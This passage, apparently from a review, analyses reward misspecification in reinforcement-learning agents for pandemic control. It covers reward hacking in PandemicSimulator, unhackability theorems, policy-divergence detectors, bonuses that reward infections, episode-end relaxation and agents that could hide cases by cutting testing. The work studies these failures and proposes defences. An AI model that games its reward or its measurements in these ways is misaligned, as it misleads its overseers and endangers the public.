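| Semi | Full | Full | 179,000 |
| Full | Semi | Full | 119,000 |

All three have the same number of days at each level, yet the interrupted lockdown costs just over half as much as the first arrangement. A full lockdown for all 30 days would cost 372,000. Even at the lowest weight, replacing its middle block with a semi-lockdown saves 50,600, equal to the penalty for 5,060 occupied beds on each of those ten days. A one-day break, which the threshold rule could produce, also resets the counter.

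This analysis is based on the formula; Iannucci and colleagues don't discuss resets or report that either controller exploited them. Resets would be hard for either controller to exploit deliberately, because both observe only bed occupancy and not how long the current restrictions have lasted. The team notes that adding the counter to the state would make the problem mathematically standard, but leaves it out for simplicity. With this reward, adding it would also make the reset easier to exploit.

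A break probably relieves some of the burden of a lockdown, but a single day at a slightly lower level can't plausibly relieve all of it. A designer could let the counter fall by one for each relaxed day instead of returning to zero. The penalty for two ten-day lockdowns separated by one relaxed day would then be 160,000, not counting the relaxed day, compared with 168,000 for 20 days without a break and 88,000 under the published formula.

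## What happens when a cost is left out of the reward

An agent would gain reward by interrupting a lockdown under Iannucci and colleagues' formula, but nobody has reported an agent learning to do it. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) looked for this kind of failure by deliberately building flawed rewards, training agents on them and measuring the damage. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that they knew of no earlier peer-reviewed paper devoted to reward hacking than this one. Later researchers have reused its COVID task to test definitions and remedies.

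Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulators, which cover road traffic, insulin dosing, an Atari game and COVID-19. The COVID simulator, PandemicSimulator, uses a population and infection settings based on data from Austin, Texas.

The true reward in the COVID task has three parts, and the main proxy has only two of them. Written as a formula,

$$r^{\text{proxy}}_t=-\left(w_h h_t+w_g g_t\right),\qquad r^{\text{true}}_t=r^{\text{proxy}}_t-w_p\,p_t$$

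where $h_t$ is the number of infections, $g_t$ is the severity of restrictions and $p_t$ is their political cost. The paper explains the political cost in words: strict rules may cause public unrest when people see few signs of infection. It prints neither a formula for $p_t$ nor the weight $w_p$.

A second COVID proxy keeps all three costs but penalises the health cost too lightly.

### Three types of flaw

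Pan and colleagues sort their nine proxies into three types, which they illustrate with a city that wants short commutes and low carbon emissions.

- **Wrong weights.** The proxy includes the right quantities but misjudges their relative importance. The city might penalise hard acceleration, which raises emissions, too lightly.
- **Wrong concept.** The proxy measures the goal by the wrong quantity. The city might reward a high average speed instead of a short average commute.
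- **Wrong scope.** The proxy covers only some places or times. If the city monitors speed only on highways, the agent can push congestion onto local streets.

Pan and colleagues classify the missing political cost as an error in the choice of concept. It could equally be classified as an error in weighting, since leaving out a term is the same as giving it a weight of zero.

Training on the proxy lowered the true reward in five of the nine cases: one of the four with wrong weights, three of the four with wrong concepts, and the only one with the wrong scope. With so few cases, this doesn't establish that wrong weights are safer than wrong concepts or scope. The size of each error matters too, and there is no common scale for comparing too light a penalty on acceleration with a missing political cost.

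### Larger networks tightened sooner

The team varied the size of the neural networks, assuming that a larger network can represent more complicated policies and so has more ways to raise its reward. As the networks grew, the proxy reward rose and the true reward fell.

In the COVID task, the larger network tightened restrictions much earlier than the smaller one. Because a small outbreak takes less time to stop, this kept both intensive-care use and the average restriction stage low, and the policy scored very well on the proxy reward. But it imposed restrictions while few people were in intensive care, and the true reward includes a political penalty for doing that.

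The true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size rather than declining smoothly, and the agent's behaviour changed at the same point. Pan and colleagues call such shifts phase transitions and found them in four of their nine cases. In the traffic simulator, small networks learned to merge a car onto a highway with little disruption, while larger ones learned to stop it on the ramp forever. Stopping the car raised the average speed of all the cars but left the passenger stranded.

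A team that tested a small network on the COVID task, found its behaviour acceptable and then enlarged it would have had little warning of a sudden drop. Reward hacking on this task doesn't require a huge network, either. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found it with two layers of 128 units, the size Kompella and colleagues used when they introduced the simulator.

In another COVID experiment, Pan and colleagues made the agent's health penalty too light and found no misalignment at any network size. This may be because early action reduces both infections and restrictions, so the best policy changes little with the reward weights. But they tested only one such proxy, and an even lighter penalty might have done harm.

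They also raised the share of the population tested at random. This gave the agent better data, but the true reward fell slightly while the proxy reward stayed about the same. More testing may have let the agent detect outbreaks and restrict people before the public noticed anything. Since the proxy reward didn't rise, this is weaker evidence of reward hacking than the result on network size.

### Why correlated rewards can part

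A designer might hope to catch a bad proxy by checking whether it correlates with the true reward. An invented example shows how this can fail:

| Policy | Proxy reward | Political cost | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never restrict | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| Restrict once hospitals are full | −60 | 5 | −65 |
| Restrict when admissions rise | −20 | 10 | −30 |
| Restrict after the first positive tests | −10 | 40 | −50 |

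Across these four policies, the correlation between the two rewards is 0.92, because the bad policies score so low on both that they dominate the calculation. But an agent trained on the proxy picks the last policy, which has a lower true reward than the third. Early in training, as the agent moves on from the first policy, improving the proxy also improves the true reward. Only near the end does improving the proxy lower the true reward, because the remaining health gains are small and the political cost of achieving them is large.

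Pan and colleagues measured correlation differently, by running one policy at a time for 30 episodes and comparing the proxy and true reward totals. They did this when agents had completed less than 1% of their training, and again when the same agents were at their highest proxy reward. The correlation was lower after training but usually still high. Among the tasks they checked, it was negative only for the traffic proxy that rewards average speed.

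This test can miss even severe reward hacking. Suppose a trained agent always locks down on day 5 and incurs a political cost of 40 in every episode. Its proxy reward varies because some outbreaks spread faster than others, but its true reward, which includes the political cost, is always 40 lower. The correlation between the two is therefore 1. Correlation ignores constant differences, so measuring it across episodes of one policy can't reveal a cost that the policy incurs every time.

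Laidlaw and colleagues examined the COVID task with the political cost left out. They first trained a reference policy, one of acceptable quality, to imitate hand-written strategies and strategies that real governments had used. The proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in the situations this policy encountered. Training on the proxy then led agents into situations that the reference policy rarely reached, where the correlation broke down.

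The agents trained on the incomplete reward had a median true reward of −29.57, compared with −12.26 for the reference policy. Agents trained on the true reward reached −2.65, so a much better policy was available, and the missing term kept the others from finding it. These are medians of five training runs. However, Laidlaw and colleagues wanted to test remedies for reward hacking, so they chose their training settings partly to make sure it would occur. Their results therefore show how severe reward hacking can be, but can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

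### When a proxy is safe to improve

Skalse and colleagues asked what it would take for a proxy to be completely safe. They call two rewards hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')>J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi')<J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

If no such policies exist, the rewards are unhackable. Switching to a policy with a higher proxy reward can then never lower the true reward, though the true reward may stay the same.

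Two kinds of unhackable pair are of little use. Equivalent rewards rank all policies the same way, so the proxy might as well be the true reward. A trivial reward gives every policy the same score, so the agent can't learn anything from it. Skalse and colleagues asked whether any other unhackable pairs exist.

Their main theorem is that two rewards that are unhackable and not trivial must be equivalent if the agent can choose from a wide enough range of policies. The range is wide enough if it contains an open set, which means that it includes some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities differ only slightly from that one's. The theorem also assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that there are at least two actions, and that every state can be reached.

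The reason is geometric. For each policy, list how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Call this list $\mathbf{x}$. The policy's total reward is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the corresponding rewards, so

$$J_{\text{proxy}}=\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{x},\qquad J_{\text{true}}=\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{x}$$

where $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{q}$ list the two rewards for each state and action. (To be exact, only the parts of $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{q}$ along directions in which $\mathbf{x}$ can change matter here.) Each reward is now an arrow pointing towards the policies it favours. If there is an angle $\theta$ between the arrows, take a small step from $\mathbf{x}$ in the direction

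$$\mathbf{d}=\frac{\mathbf{p}}{|\mathbf{p}|}-\frac{\mathbf{q}}{|\mathbf{q}|}$$

A step along $\mathbf{d}$ changes the proxy reward in proportion to $\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{d}=|\mathbf{p}|(1-\cos\theta)$, which is positive, and the true reward in proportion to $\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{d}=-|\mathbf{q}|(1-\cos\theta)$, which is negative. Such a step exists for any nonzero angle, however small, and the agent has room to take it because the set is open.

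Considering only policies that are close to the best, or only those that rarely act at random, doesn't help, because both sets still contain open sets. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures a proxy's accuracy by the same angle and concludes that optimising a misspecified proxy should often end up lowering the true reward.

However, Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent has only a finite set of policies, any reward has an unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in this result by requiring that the lists $\mathbf{x}$ for the different policies not all lie on one straight line.

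Skalse and colleagues illustrate the finite case with a robot that can clean any of three rooms. The true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. If the proxy leaves out only the kitchen, the pair of rewards is unhackable, because the missing room can never outweigh a room that the proxy counts. If the proxy counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because the proxy favours cleaning the attic alone over cleaning the other two rooms, while the true reward favours cleaning the other two.

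The same reasoning applies to a short list of lockdown calendars. If their political costs differ by less than the smallest gap between their proxy scores, leaving out the political cost can't reverse any ranking. A designer could check this for ten calendars, but not for an agent that adjusts restrictions daily in response to test results, because there are far too many possible policies and many of them will have nearly equal proxy scores.

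Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover the agents in PandemicSimulator, because they see test results instead of the full state of the epidemic, and a small network can't represent every policy. Also, under the theorem's definition, a pair of rewards is hackable even if the only policies they rank differently are ones that no agent would find in training. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this and stress that a hackable pair doesn't guarantee hacking. For example, Pan and colleagues' proxy with too light a health penalty is probably hackable, since different weights almost always reverse the order of some policies, yet training on it did no harm.

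Laidlaw and colleagues consider the definition too restrictive to be useful. They require a proxy to correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, and they call it hackable if optimising it leads to a lower true reward than the reference policy earns. Their definition is based on the policy the agent ends up with, which is closer to what a health ministry would want to know. But whether a proxy counts as hackable depends on the choice of reference policy, and a proxy can avoid the label because the reference policy is poor.

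### Detecting the shift without the true reward

Outside a simulator, nobody can check an agent's behaviour against the true reward. Pan and colleagues therefore tested whether a program could detect a bad policy by comparing the policy's actions with those of a reference policy.

For the COVID task, the researchers collected 13 policies from networks of different sizes, seven acceptable and six problematic. One researcher labelled each policy by its true reward relative to the others, and the team left out any that seemed ambiguous. The reference policy came from a small network with two layers of 16 units.

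The detectors run the suspect policy in the simulator for 200 days. Each day they compare the probabilities that it and the reference policy give to raising, lowering or keeping the stage. One measure of the difference is the Hellinger distance, which the paper defines as

$$H=\frac{1}{2}\sum_a\left(\sqrt{p_a}-\sqrt{q_a}\right)^2$$

where $p_a$ and $q_a$ are the two policies' probabilities of action $a$. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never choose the same action. Another measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, does much the same job. A detector then summarises the daily distances by their mean or by their range, and treats a higher result as more suspicious.

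The area under the curve is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen problematic policy a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing gives 50% on average. With six problematic and seven acceptable policies, there are only 42 pairs to compare:

| Detector | Area under the curve | Pairs in the right order, of 42 | False alarms when it catches all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean Jensen-Shannon | 45.2% | 19 | 5 of 7 |
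| Mean Hellinger | 59.5% | 25 | 4 of 7 |
| Range of Hellinger | 88.1% | 37 | 1 of 7 |

(The last two columns follow from the published areas and from another published score that combines missed cases with false alarms.)

The first detector did slightly worse than guessing and the second only slightly better, but the third appears to do well. This may be because a problematic policy can differ sharply from the reference policy on a few important days and hardly at all on the rest. Suppose the distance is 0.33 on five days and 0 on the other 195. The mean is then only 0.008, while the range is 0.33. A harmless policy that differs by 0.02 every day has a mean of 0.02 and a range of 0, so it ranks above the problematic policy by mean and below it by range.

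The good result is fragile because there were so few policies. All of the third detector's errors involve a single acceptable policy, which scored higher than five of the six problematic ones. If the labeller had called that policy ambiguous, the area would have been 100%. A detector that scored policies at random would rank at least 37 of the 42 pairs correctly about 1% of the time, and the best of three random detectors would do so about 3% of the time. The result is probably not luck, but the detector's accuracy on new policies could be much lower than 88%. Leaving out the ambiguous policies also made the task easier than it would be in practice.

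A health ministry with no labelled policies of its own would also have no obvious way to choose a detector in advance. On the traffic task with the wrong scope, the range of Hellinger distances scored 57.1%, while both means scored 74.6%.

### Was early lockdown a mistake?

Many epidemiologists would agree with the larger network's policy. Because hospital admissions lag infections, restrictions that work in time will often look premature. Kompella and colleagues write that the ideal response to a new disease is to stop all non-essential contact until the last infected person recovers, and that the window for doing this cheaply is very short. An agent that acts within that window keeps people healthier with fewer restrictions overall. The larger network failed in this experiment only because the experimenters had decided that early restrictions are politically damaging.

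In the insulin task, whether a policy counts as reward hacking depends on which reward the designer treats as the true one. Pan and colleagues trained agents to minimise a patient's health risk but judged them by the cost of treatment, taking the side of a patient who can't afford much insulin. Laidlaw and colleagues used the same simulator with the patient's health as the true reward and a proxy that prioritises saving money on insulin. A policy that gives more insulin to reduce risk could count as reward hacking in the first study and as good treatment in the second.

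This is a good objection to reading the COVID result as evidence against early lockdowns. But the experiment tests whether an agent trained on part of a stated goal departs from the whole of it. It did, and that finding stands even if the stated goal was unwise. A government that left public consent out of the reward because it was hard to measure would have received a policy that disregarded it, which would be a problem only if the government cared about consent.

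The unpublished weight is a more serious weakness. Suppose, for illustration, that the larger network's policy improves the proxy reward by 10 and adds 25 units of political cost. Its true reward is lower only if

$$w_p>\frac{10}{25}=0.4$$

An official would prefer the larger network's policy if they thought the right weight was 0.3, and the smaller network's if they thought it was 0.5. Publishing this break-even weight for the COVID task would let readers decide whether the agent had done anything wrong.

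## Weights, bonuses and measurements that reward the wrong outcome

A reward can include every cost its designers care about and lead an agent to a bad policy. Its weights may be out of proportion, or it may pay a bonus that the agent can earn only if people catch the disease. Scoring may stop before the last decisions have had their full effect. An agent that controls testing may be able to improve its score by finding fewer cases. Researchers have seen trained agents settle on extreme policies because of the weights or the training, but the problems with bonuses, episode ends and testing are so far only inferences from the reward formulas.

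### Weights that tip the policy to an extreme

Saeidpour and Rohani (2022), in *Optimal non-pharmaceutical intervention policy for Covid-19 epidemic via neuroevolution algorithm*, looked for the best way to let COVID-19 pass through the United Kingdom without overfilling its 4,074 intensive-care beds. Neuroevolution starts with a set of random neural networks, runs each through a simulated epidemic, and makes slightly altered copies of the highest scorers for the next round. Saeidpour and Rohani used 256 networks and 2,000 rounds. Each network observes the exact state of the epidemic and chooses a control strength $c_t$ from 0 to 1, which is the share by which restrictions cut transmission. The reward is

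$$r_t=\alpha_1\frac{R_t}{N}-\alpha_2\max\left(\frac{H_t-H_{\max}}{N},\,0\right)-\alpha_3\,c_t$$

where $R_t$ is the number of people who have recovered, $H_t$ the number in intensive care, $H_{\max}$ the number of beds and $N$ the population.

They set $\alpha_1$ to 1 and tried a range of values for the other two weights. The overload weight $\alpha_2$ made little difference, because every value they tried was large enough to keep intensive care within capacity. At the chosen value of one billion, a single patient above capacity lowers the reward by about 15 a day, while the bonus for recovered people can never exceed 1 a day. The penalty therefore acts as a hard limit, and making it ten times larger or smaller changes nothing.

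When the control weight $\alpha_3$ was above $10^{-4}$, the networks went to one of two extremes. Some eliminated transmission as fast as possible so that restrictions could end, and others did nothing. Both extremes avoid the long period of restrictions that a middle course requires. With smaller weights, the networks kept restrictions in place longer, the epidemic lasted longer, and more people ended up immune. Saeidpour and Rohani chose $10^{-4}$ as the middle ground and say that the choice between extremes depends on the policy maker's priorities.

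The sensitivity is an observed result, but the printed formula doesn't explain why the change comes at $10^{-4}$. At that weight, a year of total lockdown subtracts less than 0.04 from the reward, while having half the population recovered adds 0.5 every day. The code may scale the terms differently, so the number isn't a safe guide for other models. A designer who had tested only the overload weight would have concluded that the reward was robust.

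The effect of a weight also depends on what causes the harm it applies to. In *A Data-Driven Pandemic Simulator with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Zhang and colleagues' agent chose minimal restrictions when the reward stressed psychological burden and strict lockdowns when it stressed the economy. The agent probably chose lockdowns in the second case because infections also damage the economy, so ending the epidemic can limit the loss even though lockdowns do economic harm themselves. The psychological term, as Bolshov and Chumachenko describe it, grows only with the strictness of the restrictions, so the obvious way to reduce it is to restrict less. The simulation was also small and short, with 500 people, 50 days and a decision every five days from day ten, so an early lockdown had little time to offset its own burden by making later restrictions unnecessary.

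### Training that gets stuck in lockdown

An agent can also end up at an extreme that isn't the best policy even under its own reward. Song, Zong and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforced Epidemic Control*, trained an agent called DURLECA to limit travel between 323 regions of Beijing, using mobile-phone data that cover 544,623 residents. Every four hours, the agent decides what share of the people who want to travel from each region to each other region may do so. With $K$ regions, its reward is

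$$r_t=-k_h\exp\left(\frac{\bar H_t}{H_0}\right)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i}\exp\left(\frac{L_{i,t}}{L_0}\right)m_{i,t}$$

Here $\bar H_t$ is the average number of patients in a region, $m_{i,t}$ is the travel the agent blocks from region $i$ relative to that region's normal travel, and $L_{i,t}$ is the sum of the region's past restrictions, with older ones counting progressively less. The constants $k_h$, $H_0$ and $L_0$ act as weights, which Song and colleagues mainly set to 1, 3 and 72.

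The exponentials make the penalties for some mistakes enormous. If nobody intervenes, the average region has about 158 patients at the peak, and the first term alone then gives a penalty of roughly $6\times10^{22}$ in a single time step. A citywide lockdown holds the peak at 1.4 patients, which reduces that penalty to 1.6. The penalty for lockdown also grows exponentially, but it levels off because old restrictions fade. One large outbreak during training therefore gives an agent a strong incentive to lock the city down, and the agent may never discover that a milder policy would have worked. Song and colleagues call this a local optimum, a policy that scores better than similar ones but worse than some very different one.

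The training setup includes two precautions. Early in training, the agent sometimes follows a simple hand-written strategy that closes a region with patients unless the region has already been under heavy restrictions. The agent relies on this strategy less as training goes on. An episode also ends with a large penalty if infections or any region's accumulated restrictions exceed their limit.

To test the precautions, the team removed each in turn. They trained every version five times and reported the run with the highest reward:

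| Version | Travel retained | Residents infected |
|---|---|---|
| Both precautions | 76% | 1.1% |
| No hand-written guidance | 0% | 0.3% |
| No limits on infections or restrictions | 75% | 5.1% |

(The infection percentages follow from the published averages per region.)

Without guidance, even the best run locked down the whole city. Without the limits, four of the five runs also ended in a citywide lockdown. The table shows the fifth, which had the highest reward, so the four lockdowns were worse policies under the team's reward. This supports Song and colleagues' diagnosis that the problem was the search for a policy, not the balance of the weights.

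Of the two precautions, guidance changes only what the agent tries, while a large penalty for restricting a region too long changes the reward during training. The limits may therefore have helped partly by lowering the reward for a long lockdown, not just by helping the agent find a better policy.

Changing DURLECA's weights did not throw it to either extreme, at least over the range that Song and colleagues tried. A higher $H_0$ makes patients less costly:

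| $H_0$ | Travel retained | Residents infected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 76% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 90% | 13.2% |

Song and colleagues interpret these results as sensible adaptation to cities with different hospital capacities. But going from 3 to 10 adds another 14 percentage points of travel and leads to nearly twelve times as many infections, a trade many officials would refuse. Lowering $L_0$ from 72 to 48, which penalizes repeated restrictions more heavily, had a similar effect, raising travel to 88% and infections to 9.1% of residents.

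### Bonuses that only an infection can earn

The agent in *Optimization of Infectious Disease Intervention Measures Based on Reinforcement Learning* earns a bonus when people recover. The health part of its reward, for a simulation fitted to UK data, is

$$r^{H}_t=N_R-\omega_1N_I-\omega_2N_S-\omega_3N_D$$

where the four counts are new recoveries, infections, severe cases and deaths. Rewarding recoveries sounds harmless, but nobody can recover without first catching the virus.

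Consider one extra infection. Let $s$ be the probability that it becomes severe and $d$ the probability that it is fatal, and let recovery, severe illness and death come $n_R$, $n_S$ and $n_D$ weeks later. Leaving aside anyone this person goes on to infect, the infection raises the total health reward if

$$(1-d)\,\gamma^{\,n_R}>\omega_1+s\,\omega_2\,\gamma^{\,n_S}+d\,\omega_3\,\gamma^{\,n_D}$$

The left side is the expected recovery bonus and the right side is the expected penalties. The study uses weekly steps and a discount factor of 0.99, so a two-week wait reduces the bonus by only 2%.

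The paper refers readers to a code repository but doesn't print the three weights, so readers can't tell from the text whether the reward satisfies this condition. The left side is always below 1, so an infection always lowers the health reward if $\omega_1$ is 1 or more. If $\omega_1$ is below 1, the effect depends on the other weights too. Suppose 5% of infections become severe after one week, 1% are fatal after three weeks, and everyone else recovers after two. The expected bonus is then 0.97. With weights of 0.5 for infections, 1 for severe cases and 10 for deaths, the expected penalties come to 0.65, so each infection adds about 0.32 to the total on average. Raising the weight on deaths to 50 brings the penalties to 1.03 and removes the incentive to allow infections.

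The bonus adds very little in return for this risk. If every infection ends in recovery or death before the episode does, recoveries equal infections minus deaths, and without discounting the health reward adds up to

$$(1-\omega_1)\times\text{infections}-\omega_2\times\text{severe cases}-(1+\omega_3)\times\text{deaths}$$

A designer could get the same total by dropping the recovery bonus, reducing the weight on infections by 1 and increasing the weight on deaths by 1. This form makes the danger easy to see, because any $\omega_1$ below 1 becomes a negative penalty, which rewards infections. If $\omega_1$ is exactly 1, an infection carries no penalty unless it becomes severe or fatal.

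The trained agents didn't behave as though they gained from infections. The most successful one imposed a strong lockdown with testing and contact tracing as soon as it detected the epidemic, and about 300,000 people caught the virus, compared with 2.9 million in the simulation fitted to the UK's actual response. This doesn't show whether the weights meet the condition, however, because the economic part of the reward subtracts the lost output of people who are ill, in quarantine or dead, and that may have been enough to make infections unattractive.

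Saeidpour and Rohani deliberately reward infection. They acknowledge that countries that suppressed the virus early did best on both health and the economy, but argue that suppression might fail where the public resists government controls. They therefore looked for the best policy for reaching herd immunity, the point at which so many people are immune that the epidemic shrinks without restrictions. Each day, their bonus counts everyone who has recovered so far, so an early infection adds more to the total reward than a late one.

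The resulting policy tightens restrictions sharply at first, keeps increasing them for about ten weeks, and then gradually eases them. Intensive care stays close to full throughout. For comparison, Saeidpour and Rohani held restrictions at one constant level, just strict enough to keep the peak within capacity. That plan left far fewer people immune than herd immunity requires.

With the model's $R_0$ of 2.3, herd immunity requires about 57% of the population, or 37.5 million people, to have had the virus. Under the model's parameters, about 0.43% of infectious people enter intensive care, or roughly 160,000 patients. The model has no deaths, so patients leave intensive care only by joining the recovered, where they add to the bonus. The incentive to infect people is deliberate, but the reward doesn't account for deaths, which would matter most in deciding whether herd immunity is worth pursuing.

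The penalty on distance from a target, discussed earlier, also implicitly rewards additional infections when the target is above zero and infections are below it. Beregi and Parag chose a target above zero because eliminating a disease is difficult when infections keep arriving from elsewhere. Their reason makes sense for a country with open borders, but it doesn't make an additional infection desirable.

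### The last weeks before scoring stops

An agent that can tell when an episode will end has little reason to act on a late surge. In the town with 100 hospital beds, restrictions take ten days to affect demand for beds, so such an agent would probably lift them for the last ten days, whatever the state of the epidemic.

This saves up to ten days of lockdown within the episode. But ten days after the episode ends, demand is 4.4 times what it would have been under lockdown. Returning to the lower level would take ten days of lockdown later, when the town could otherwise have been open. The agent has therefore only postponed the lockdown, and the hospital may overflow in the meantime.

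The same effect appears in a second calculation by Saeidpour and Rohani, who used optimal-control theory to check their networks. For this check, they made the cost of restrictions proportional to $c_t^2$ and simplified the other terms. The best control strength at each moment is then

$$c^{*}_t=\frac{(\lambda_S-\lambda_E)\,\beta S_tI_t}{2\alpha_3N}$$

kept between 0 and 1. (The printed version omits $S_t$, apparently by mistake.) The quantities $\lambda_S$ and $\lambda_E$ measure how much future reward would change with one more susceptible or one more exposed person, so their difference is the value of preventing an infection. When the episode ends there is no future reward, both quantities are zero, and the best control strength is zero even if the virus is spreading rapidly. This follows from their equations, though they don't discuss it, and it does little harm if the epidemic is already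 over by then.

A terminal cost can correct the problem by charging the agent for the situation it leaves behind. In the 100-bed town, each doubling of demand by the end saves 14/3, or about 4.7, days of lockdown, so the charge should be

$$\frac{14}{3}\log_2\frac{D_{T+10}}{D^{*}}$$

where $D_{T+10}$ is the demand for beds ten days after the end, and $D^{*}$ is any fixed reference level. Letting demand double then costs exactly as much as it saves. The ten-day offset is essential. Nothing the agent does in the last ten days can change demand on the final day, so a charge based on that day's beds would leave the incentive to reopen untouched. In a real application, designers would have to estimate the right charge, and one that is much too large would make the agent lock down unnecessarily at the end.

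Algorithms that estimate future reward have another option. After an ordinary step, such an algorithm moves its estimate for the action it took towards

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

where $Q(s',a')$ is the estimated reward from taking action $a'$ in the new state $s'$ and continuing from there. If the program treats the last step as a true ending, it drops the second part, and the agent learns that nothing comes afterwards. Keeping the second part on the last step makes the cut-off an interruption instead. The final state then gets a value based on what the agent has learned from similar states in the middle of an episode. If no similar states occur earlier, for example because immunity is high only near the end, the estimate may be poor.

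Colas and colleagues recommend this approach. They advise hiding the end signal from the agent and note that standard implementations often ignore the issue. They add that evolutionary algorithms can't use the approach, because they compare only the totals for whole episodes. The networks in the neuroevolution study are therefore exposed to the problem.

Even when the date is hidden, an agent could estimate it from other observations. In Colas and colleagues' Paris test, the agent observes cumulative deaths and economic losses, which only increase and so could serve as a rough clock. Continuing the value estimate past the cut-off makes a clock much less useful, because the end of the episode no longer changes the reward.

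Colas and colleagues argue for their advice but don't support it with an experiment. The agents trained on UK data make only 19 weekly decisions per episode, so the approaching end would affect their choices early, but the published descriptions of their policies don't mention any relaxation in the final weeks. One agent, which had stopped testing and tracing after its first strong lockdown, resumed both in those weeks. The agents' reward may help prevent relaxation near the end, because it penalises an infection when it happens rather than later, if the person dies.

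### When the agent controls the measurement

An agent that controls testing can reduce a penalty on reported cases by testing less. If the reward subtracts one point for each reported case and has no other terms, the highest-scoring policy is to stop testing, even if testing greatly reduces infections.

A penalty for deaths can counteract this if it is heavy enough. Here is an invented month under two policies:

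| | Wide testing | Little testing |
|---|---|---|
| Infections | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Share that tests find | 40% | 5% |
| Reported cases | 800 | 300 |
| Deaths | 10 | 30 |

With a penalty of 10 points per death, wide testing scores −900 and little testing scores −600, even though little testing leads to 4,000 more infections and 20 more deaths. Wide testing scores higher only if the penalty is more than 25 points per death. If officials count a death only when the person had tested positive, even a heavy penalty may fail, because cutting tests also reduces the number of deaths counted.

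Kao, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *A dynamic approach to support outbreak management using reinforcement learning*, gave their agent this kind of control. It sets limits on movement and the extent of screening every day in simulated versions of Tokyo, Osaka, Okinawa and Hokkaido. Infectious people whom the screening reaches go into quarantine. The reward is

$$r_t=e_t-a\,k_t-b\,d_t-s_t-q_t$$

where $e_t$ is economic activity, $k_t$ is confirmed cases, $d_t$ is deaths, $s_t$ is the amount of screening and $q_t$ is the quarantine rate. The team chose the weights $a$ and $b$ by running simulations.

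Reducing screening directly lowers the last two penalties. It may also lower the penalty for confirmed cases, but Kao and colleagues don't explain how an infection becomes a confirmed case in the epidemic model that produces the count. The agent could lower that count by screening less if the model includes only infections that screening finds, but not if it includes every infectious person.

In the simulation of Japan's fifth wave, the agent's median screening level was close to the maximum in Tokyo, Osaka and Hokkaido, and the peak number of infectious people fell from 165 to 35. Kao and colleagues take the agent's heavy screening, despite the penalty, as confirmation that screening works.

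Okinawa was the exception, with a median screening level near zero. Kao and colleagues think the agent treated Okinawa as a low-risk region, partly because of its low death rates. An agent gaming the case count would also stop screening, so the number of infectious people is a better check than the number of confirmed cases. Kao and colleagues report an average of 14 infectious people in Okinawa at the peak of the simulated fifth wave without the agent, and five with it. These figures show no sign of a hidden outbreak, but they are small because the whole simulation contains only 500 people.

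The agent in *Optimization of Infectious Disease Intervention Measures Based on Reinforcement Learning* also controls testing. As the paper describes it, the health reward counts infected people in the simulation rather than positive tests, so reducing testing wouldn't hide infections from the score.

The risk that an agent will game its reward through testing is therefore only inferred, since neither of these studies demonstrates it. Researchers can avoid it in a simulator by scoring the infections that the simulator records. A health ministry that retrained an agent on real data would have no such record, and reported cases would be the most readily available substitute. Whether an agent gains by finding infections or by missing them depends on what the reward counts, though. Eva, the Greek border-testing system, was rewarded for finding infected travellers, so missing them could only lower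 its score.

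## Training methods that tolerate a flawed reward

Designers can rewrite a reward formula once they notice that it rewards infections, but an omission is harder to fix because they may not know that anything is missing. Since 2024, researchers have proposed four training methods for rewards with such omissions and tried them on the pandemic task described earlier, in which the proxy reward leaves out the political damage restrictions cause. Two of the methods keep the proxy and limit how far the agent can exploit it. The other two use comparisons between outcomes to correct the proxy or to build a reward from scratch.

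### Staying close to a reference policy

The hacked policies that Laidlaw and colleagues studied went wrong in situations that the reference policy rarely reached, where the proxy no longer tracked the true reward. To counter this, the researchers penalise the agent for spending time there.

A situation here is a state of the simulated epidemic together with the action the agent takes in it. Let $\mu_\pi(x)$ be the share of its time that policy $\pi$ spends in situation $x$, with later visits discounted, and let $\mu_{\text{ref}}(x)$ be the reference policy's share. The chi-squared divergence measures how far apart the two policies are:

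$$\chi^2=\sum_x\frac{\big(\mu_\pi(x)-\mu_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

The division makes $\chi^2$ large when the trained agent often enters situations that are rare under the reference policy. For example, the agent might spend 20% of its days under strict restrictions with few infections. With all other situations grouped together, $\chi^2$ is 0.11 if the reference policy spends 10% of its days that way and 3.65 if it spends only 1%.

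Now let $r$ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over the situations that the reference policy visits. Let $\Delta$ be the agent's gain over the reference policy in average proxy reward, and $G$ its gain in average true reward, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$G\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

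The proof splits the standardised proxy into $r$ times the true reward and a remainder with variance $1-r^2$, which an agent can exploit. An agent that spends its time differently from the reference policy can gain at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$ from the remainder, so any further proxy gain must come from the true reward.

With a correlation of 0.9 and a reference policy that spends 1% of its days in the suspicious situation, the agent in the example has to raise the proxy by 0.83 standard deviations before the bound guarantees any improvement. The required gain falls to 0.15 standard deviations if the reference policy spends 10% of its days there.

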